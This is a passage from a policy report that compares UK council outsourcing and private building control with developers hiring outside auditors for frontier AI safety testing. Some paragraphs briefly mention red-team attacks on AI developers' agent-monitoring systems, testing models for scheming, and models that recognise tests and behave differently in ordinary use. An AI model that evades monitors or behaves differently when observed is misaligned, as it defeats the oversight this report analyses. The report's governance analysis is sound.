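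Bath never tried to rebuild its DSO after its buyout company collapsed. Barnet's decision to take back finance and strategic personnel work suggests it wanted more direct control of the services through which it oversaw everything else, but the fraud there was also a good reason to take them back. Housing companies are a poor guide to how hard it would be to rebuild a lost department, because councils can take them back easily.

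### Who knows enough about AI

If developers handed all their safety testing to outsiders, they would lose some of the people who could design a good test or recognise a bad audit. They would still employ the engineers who build the models, so they would probably lose less expertise than a council that sells its highways department. But those engineers may not know much about testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, for example.

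So far, developers are mostly adding outside tests to their own. OpenAI says independent evaluations supplement its own. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and the accord requires an internal safety team as well as an outside auditor. A developer could lose its in-house knowledge if it later decided that paying for both was wasteful.

Governments have a different problem, because most never had this knowledge. The UK institute is the main exception, but its whole technical staff might be smaller than the number of people the six signatories would need for thorough audits. The European Union's AI Office buys some technical help from METR, which also receives funding from the UK institute. Buying help is a sensible way to start, but a regulator that relies on an evaluator for its methods will struggle to judge that evaluator's work. The regulators that members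 of Congress have proposed would also have to recruit from the small group of people who have this knowledge.

One rule let councils withhold some professional work from bidding. A regulator could similarly run a share of the safety tests itself each year, even if outside firms could do them more cheaply. This would partly remedy the loss of in-house knowledge, because the regulator's staff would know how long a good test takes and where it tends to go wrong.

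### The case for outside firms

Outside firms also bring knowledge that a developer may not have. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, Apollo in deceptive behaviour and Transluce in what happens inside a model. A single developer might not need each kind of specialist all year, but a firm with several clients can keep them busy. For GPT-5, OpenAI used outside groups to test long autonomous tasks, scheming, the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. It says such teams use their own methods, so they are more likely to notice something its own tests were not designed to find.

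Outside testers using new methods have already found faults. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The later work on OpenAI's monitoring system also took only three weeks, with one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. The developers' own staff could have made similar attempts, but people who build a system tend to share assumptions about how it might fail.

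The two exercises also show why it helps an evaluator to work for several developers. OpenAI is very unlikely to let Anthropic's staff attack its monitoring system, but it let METR do so after METR had recently done the same at Anthropic. METR could reuse what it had learned about how such systems fail, within the limits of confidentiality. Refuse contractors had a similar advantage over a DSO because they could compare rounds in many towns.

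Outsiders can also tell the public things that a developer could not credibly say about itself. Anthropic argues that an evaluator can read information too sensitive to publish and still give the public a reasoned conclusion.

Each additional firm with access gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

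## Does the council record carry over to AI audits?

The council record suggests an argument against letting AI developers buy their own audits:

1. Where price decided who won the work, council contractors neglected quality that was hard to describe and check.
2. The form of the contract caused the neglect. The supplier agreed a price for work that the buyer could only partly specify and inspect, and kept whatever it saved by doing less.
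3. The audits that AI developers buy have the same form.
4. Nothing else, such as the auditor's reputation, professional rules, liability or publication, makes up for it.

If all four premises are true, these audits will probably fail in the same way. But the argument can be weak even if each premise is plausible. If the first is 80 per cent likely, and each later one is 80 per cent likely when those before it are true, the chance that all four are true is only 41 per cent (0.8⁴). The audits could also fail for other reasons.

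Nobody appears to have published a comparison of UK council contracts with AI audits, so the inference from one to the other is this report's own. The closest work draws on other fields. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) compares nine US auditing regimes for high-risk activities, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) looks for lessons in fields such as accounting. Mendelson, in *Supervising Outsourcing*, treats private checks on whether firms comply with regulations as a form of government outsourcing, but doesn't discuss councils or AI.

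### Did contractors neglect what was hard to check?

Price usually decided who won council contracts. The evidence that hard-to-observe quality then suffered is weaker, and the best of it comes from ambulances in Stockholm. Epstein argues in *Contract Theory and the Failures of Public-Private Contracting* that contracts for American prisons and welfare offices also tend to save money at the expense of quality. Swedish elderly care is a counterexample.

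The failures that council officers noticed were mostly in simple work, which suggests weak enforcement more than gaps in the specification. But officers were also most likely to notice failures in simple work, and no survey would have recorded a contractor's neglect of something that nobody could check.

The first premise is therefore plausible, but the council record is little use for testing it. The record is better evidence that contractors often neglected even simple tasks when they faced little penalty for it. If auditors behave the same way, writing a precise test into an audit contract will not ensure that they run it properly.

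### Were the contracts to blame?

Councils were short of money while they were tendering. Walsh and Davis, quoted by the Centre for Public Services, said that financial cuts and competition "interacted strongly" in some councils. In others, earlier savings had left so little to cut that tendering might increase costs.

The law was the same for every council, but the results varied widely. The Centre cites a London Business School study in which refuse costs rose in one council in ten and fell by more than 40 per cent in one in five. The largest authorities, mostly metropolitan districts, made the largest savings. The Centre points out that these districts also had severe budget cuts, though economies of scale could explain some of the difference.

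If cuts and tendering made each other's effects worse, there is no single answer to how much damage each did. Suppose inspectors score a park's upkeep out of 100. Cuts alone would lower the score by 2 points and tendering alone by 1, but together they lower it by 8. Tendering seems responsible for 6 of the 8 points, because the park would have lost only 2 without it, but by the same reasoning the cuts seem responsible for 7.

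In-house teams had some of the same faults as private firms. The Centre said that services suffered even where the council's own workforce won the contract, and blamed the process of competition. This is a good objection to blaming private ownership, but a weaker one to blaming the form of the contract, because an in-house team, known as a direct service organisation (DSO), also had to do specified work at the price it had bid and make a financial return.

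Public employees can fail without any such arrangement. Wilkins (2019), in *The Government's failing building regulation reform*, an opinion piece defending private inspectors, notes that council inspectors visited Grenfell Tower 16 times. That failure looks mainly like one of competence. But commercial pressure can affect council staff as well. According to Fire Safety Matters' *Panel reports on broken Building Control system*, an independent panel found that pressure on some councils to run building control as a business for clients had worsened their conflict of interest.

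So the form of the contract was probably one of several causes. AI developers may have more money for audits than councils had for street sweeping, but they have less time. Brundage and colleagues say that outside evaluators often get only days and rarely more than a few weeks, whereas aviation certification takes months. Budget cuts seem to have made loosely written council contracts more harmful, and launch deadlines could do the same to loosely written audit contracts.

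### When the buyer is the one under inspection

Councils generally wanted clean streets, and their client-side staff checked the sweeping on behalf of residents, who could vote the councillors out. Boeger (2024), in *Problems in Public Service Outsourcing*, explains that once the state outsources a service, the public controls it mainly through the contract. When an AI developer hires an auditor, no public body signs the contract, and the developer is paying for scrutiny of itself.

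The AI case is harder because the buyer may gain from poor work. Suppose an auditor can save £100,000 by leaving out a difficult test. The test has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a fault and delaying a launch, which would cost the developer £20m, so leaving it out saves the developer £2m on average. If the fault would do £50m of damage to the public, the public loses £5m on average. The auditor and the developer gain £2.1m between them, and neither has a reason to complain.

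When a contractor leaves a lane unswept, the council loses a service it wanted and, if it finds out, can deduct money from the contractor's pay. More inspections or larger deductions could have solved much of the councils' problem, but they would not help with AI audits, because the developer being audited would have to impose them on the auditor.

The developer would want the test if an undiscovered fault would cost it more than the £20m delay, perhaps through lawsuits or lost customers. Many developers may also fear doing serious harm. The conflict is worst for faults that mainly harm other people.

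An AI auditor also does a different kind of work from a street-cleaning contractor, because the auditor's job is to inspect. The auditor is like the council officer who checks the street, while the developer's own safety work is like the sweeping.

| | Street cleaning | Private building control | Frontier AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The contractor or DSO | The builder | The developer |
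| Who checks it | A client-side officer | An inspector | An auditor |
| Who hires the checker | The council | The builder | The developer |
| Who suffers if the checker misses a fault | Residents | Occupants | Users and the public |

The third premise is therefore false if it means that an AI audit resembles an ordinary council contract. Most of the research on how tendering affected cost and quality covers firms hired to provide services rather than to inspect other firms' work. Building control is a much closer match, but the evidence on it comes largely from inquiries into failures, which cannot show how often inspectors gave in to builders.

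AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a similar conflict of interest in plans to have government-licensed private bodies compete to certify AI developers. Under these plans, which include the FRONTIER Act now before Congress, developers would typically choose and pay their certifier. Licensing could exclude incompetent certifiers, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the competent ones.

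In the nine regimes that *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* compares, public bodies were more involved where mistakes could harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, information was sensitive or the market had only a few large companies. Frontier AI has all these features. The pattern doesn't prove that public involvement made the audits better, since governments may have stepped in where the stakes were highest. The paper recommends combining a public auditor with private firms appointed from a pool according to their expertise.

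### A safety team hired back as the auditor

Suppose a developer's 30-person safety team resigns and forms a company, and the developer hires that company days later as its outside auditor. The same people would be running the same tests on the same models.

The White House accord does not define independence, so the developer could say it had hired an independent external auditor. It would still need an internal safety team, but it could staff the team with new recruits.

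The new company gets all its income from one client. Its staff designed many of the controls they now assess, which is the conflict Desai warned about. They no longer attend the meetings where managers decide whether to launch a model, so they may have less influence than before. They are also hard to replace because nobody else knows the system as well.

Councils that sold a department to its managers created much the same arrangement. The Centre for Public Services wrote in 1997 that, after such a sale, quality relied totally on the council's ability to design, specify and enforce the contract. The people best able to do this had often just left the council. In Bradford, the managers who wanted to buy the school meals service had drawn up most of its specification.

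The move could still do some good. As employees, the team probably could not publish criticism of the developer without permission, but the contract could give their company that right. They would also know where to look for faults, which an auditor from elsewhere might take months to learn.

Other changes would make the company more independent. With nine more clients of the same size, it would lose only a tenth of its income if this developer dropped it. If a regulator appointed the company and paid its fees, the developer could not reward a lenient report. But the staff would still judge their own designs, and might own shares in the developer.

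*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects private overseers to draw at least some of their expertise from the AI industry. It suggests requiring them to sell their shares, barring recent industry employees from their boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. With a cap of 25 per cent, an audit firm of 40 could hire only ten of the former team of 30. If the team were barred only from the board, its members could still carry out the audit.

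Such rules have a drawback when only a few hundred people specialise in this work. A two-year waiting period, for example, would weaken old loyalties, but much of what the team knew would be out of date by the end of it.

Hiring a separate company thus adds little independence by itself. Independence depends more on who can end the contract, whether the auditors designed what they are checking, and whether they can publish their findings. A developer could get all three wrong even if it hired a firm whose staff had never worked for it.

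### What might keep auditors honest anyway

An AI audit can be easier to check afterwards than street sweeping. If the developer keeps a copy of the model, another auditor can rerun a test months later, but nobody can go back and inspect how clean a street was the week before.

Even a small chance of being caught by another team could deter careless work. Suppose an auditor saves £200,000 by cutting corners but would lose £5m of future business if caught. Cutting corners would lose the auditor money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 4 per cent (£200,000 ÷ £5m).

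However, the £5m depends on who hires the auditors. Insurers and regulators would probably avoid a firm with a reputation for missing faults. A developer might prefer such a firm if the developer's customers still accepted its reports. Reputation is therefore a much better safeguard when the people who rely on an audit also choose the auditor.

Tests are also hard to repeat. Brundage and colleagues report that many evaluations use secret prompts or settings that nobody has fully documented. When their systems are overloaded, developers sometimes switch to a weaker version of a model without telling the testers. Public reports often omit so many details that independent verification is nearly impossible. A second auditor also cannot exactly repeat a staff interview. Even an exact repeat of a test could mislead if the model recognises the test both times and behaves differently in ordinary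 use.

Professional rules could help, but they are new and mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes them can hire an auditor that doesn't follow them. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published an initial set of standards.

*Outsider Oversight* proposes a board with more power over auditors. The board could discipline auditors who broke the rules, bar them from selling other services to companies they audit, and make developers change auditors periodically. The ban on other services would deal with firms that earn more from helping a developer than from auditing it. Auditors would still miss things. Brundage and colleagues conclude from financial auditing, which has far stronger rules, that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

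Legal liability could lead developers to seek either thorough audits or lenient ones. A company that expects to pay for the harm its models do has a reason to find faults early, but it may also want a favourable report to show a court that it took reasonable care. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut passed an AI law in 2026 that lets the state approve up to five private verifiers in a pilot scheme. Their certificates would help a developer in court without fully protecting it. Developers will want thorough work if judges look closely at what is behind a certificate, but they can choose the least demanding verifier if judges accept any approved certificate.

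Publication has already partly made up for the form of the contract. METR published its doubts about how Anthropic had described the pace of its research, even though METR depends on Anthropic for access. But the accord does not guarantee publication, and a cautious auditor working for a less cooperative developer might have none of these protections.

### A weak audit may be better than self-assessment

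Without a hired auditor, many developers would assess themselves. Suppose a model has ten serious faults and the developer's own team finds five. Even a poor auditor that finds only one in five of the rest will, on average, find one more, leaving four undetected instead of five.

How much a weak audit adds depends on the developer's own team. If the team finds nine of the ten faults, the auditor has only a one-in-five chance of finding the last, but if the team finds two, the auditor finds 1.6 more on average. Boyne, Gould-Williams and colleagues (1999), in *Competitive Tendering and Best Value in Local Government*, similarly argued that councils should consider both organisational performance and the cost of contracting when choosing between in-house and outside supply.

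Outsiders do find safety problems that developers miss. Brundage and colleagues say that government institutes in the UK and the US have found such problems before a model's release, and that the developers then fixed them. This is good evidence for outside testing, but weaker evidence for hired auditors, because the institutes are public bodies with their own budgets.

An audit can do harm if it gives people false confidence. In the example, reducing the number of faults from five to four cuts the harm by a fifth if the faults are equally serious and people use the model as before. But if the audit reassures customers and they increase their use by more than 25 per cent in situations where the faults matter, the total harm will be greater than without the audit.

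The developer may also become less careful. If its own team relies on the auditor and finds only three of the ten faults, the auditor will find 1.4 of the other seven on average, leaving 5.6 faults, which is more than if the developer had worked alone. But Brundage and colleagues think that developers who expect an outside review may invest in better safeguards earlier.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger for frontier AI. In Kensington and Chelsea, the auditors' top rating for the housing company before the Grenfell fire was probably worse than no rating, because without it councillors might have asked whether anyone had checked.

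The list of exclusions that Desai wants in every report would cost little and make customers less likely to be falsely confident. It would do less to reduce the developer's own complacency, because the developer already knows how little work it paid the auditor to do.

Politicians could also require independently appointed auditors instead of leaving developers to assess themselves. If they treat the accord as a reason not to, weak audits could prevent better ones. For now, though, most developers without a hired auditor would probably check their own work.
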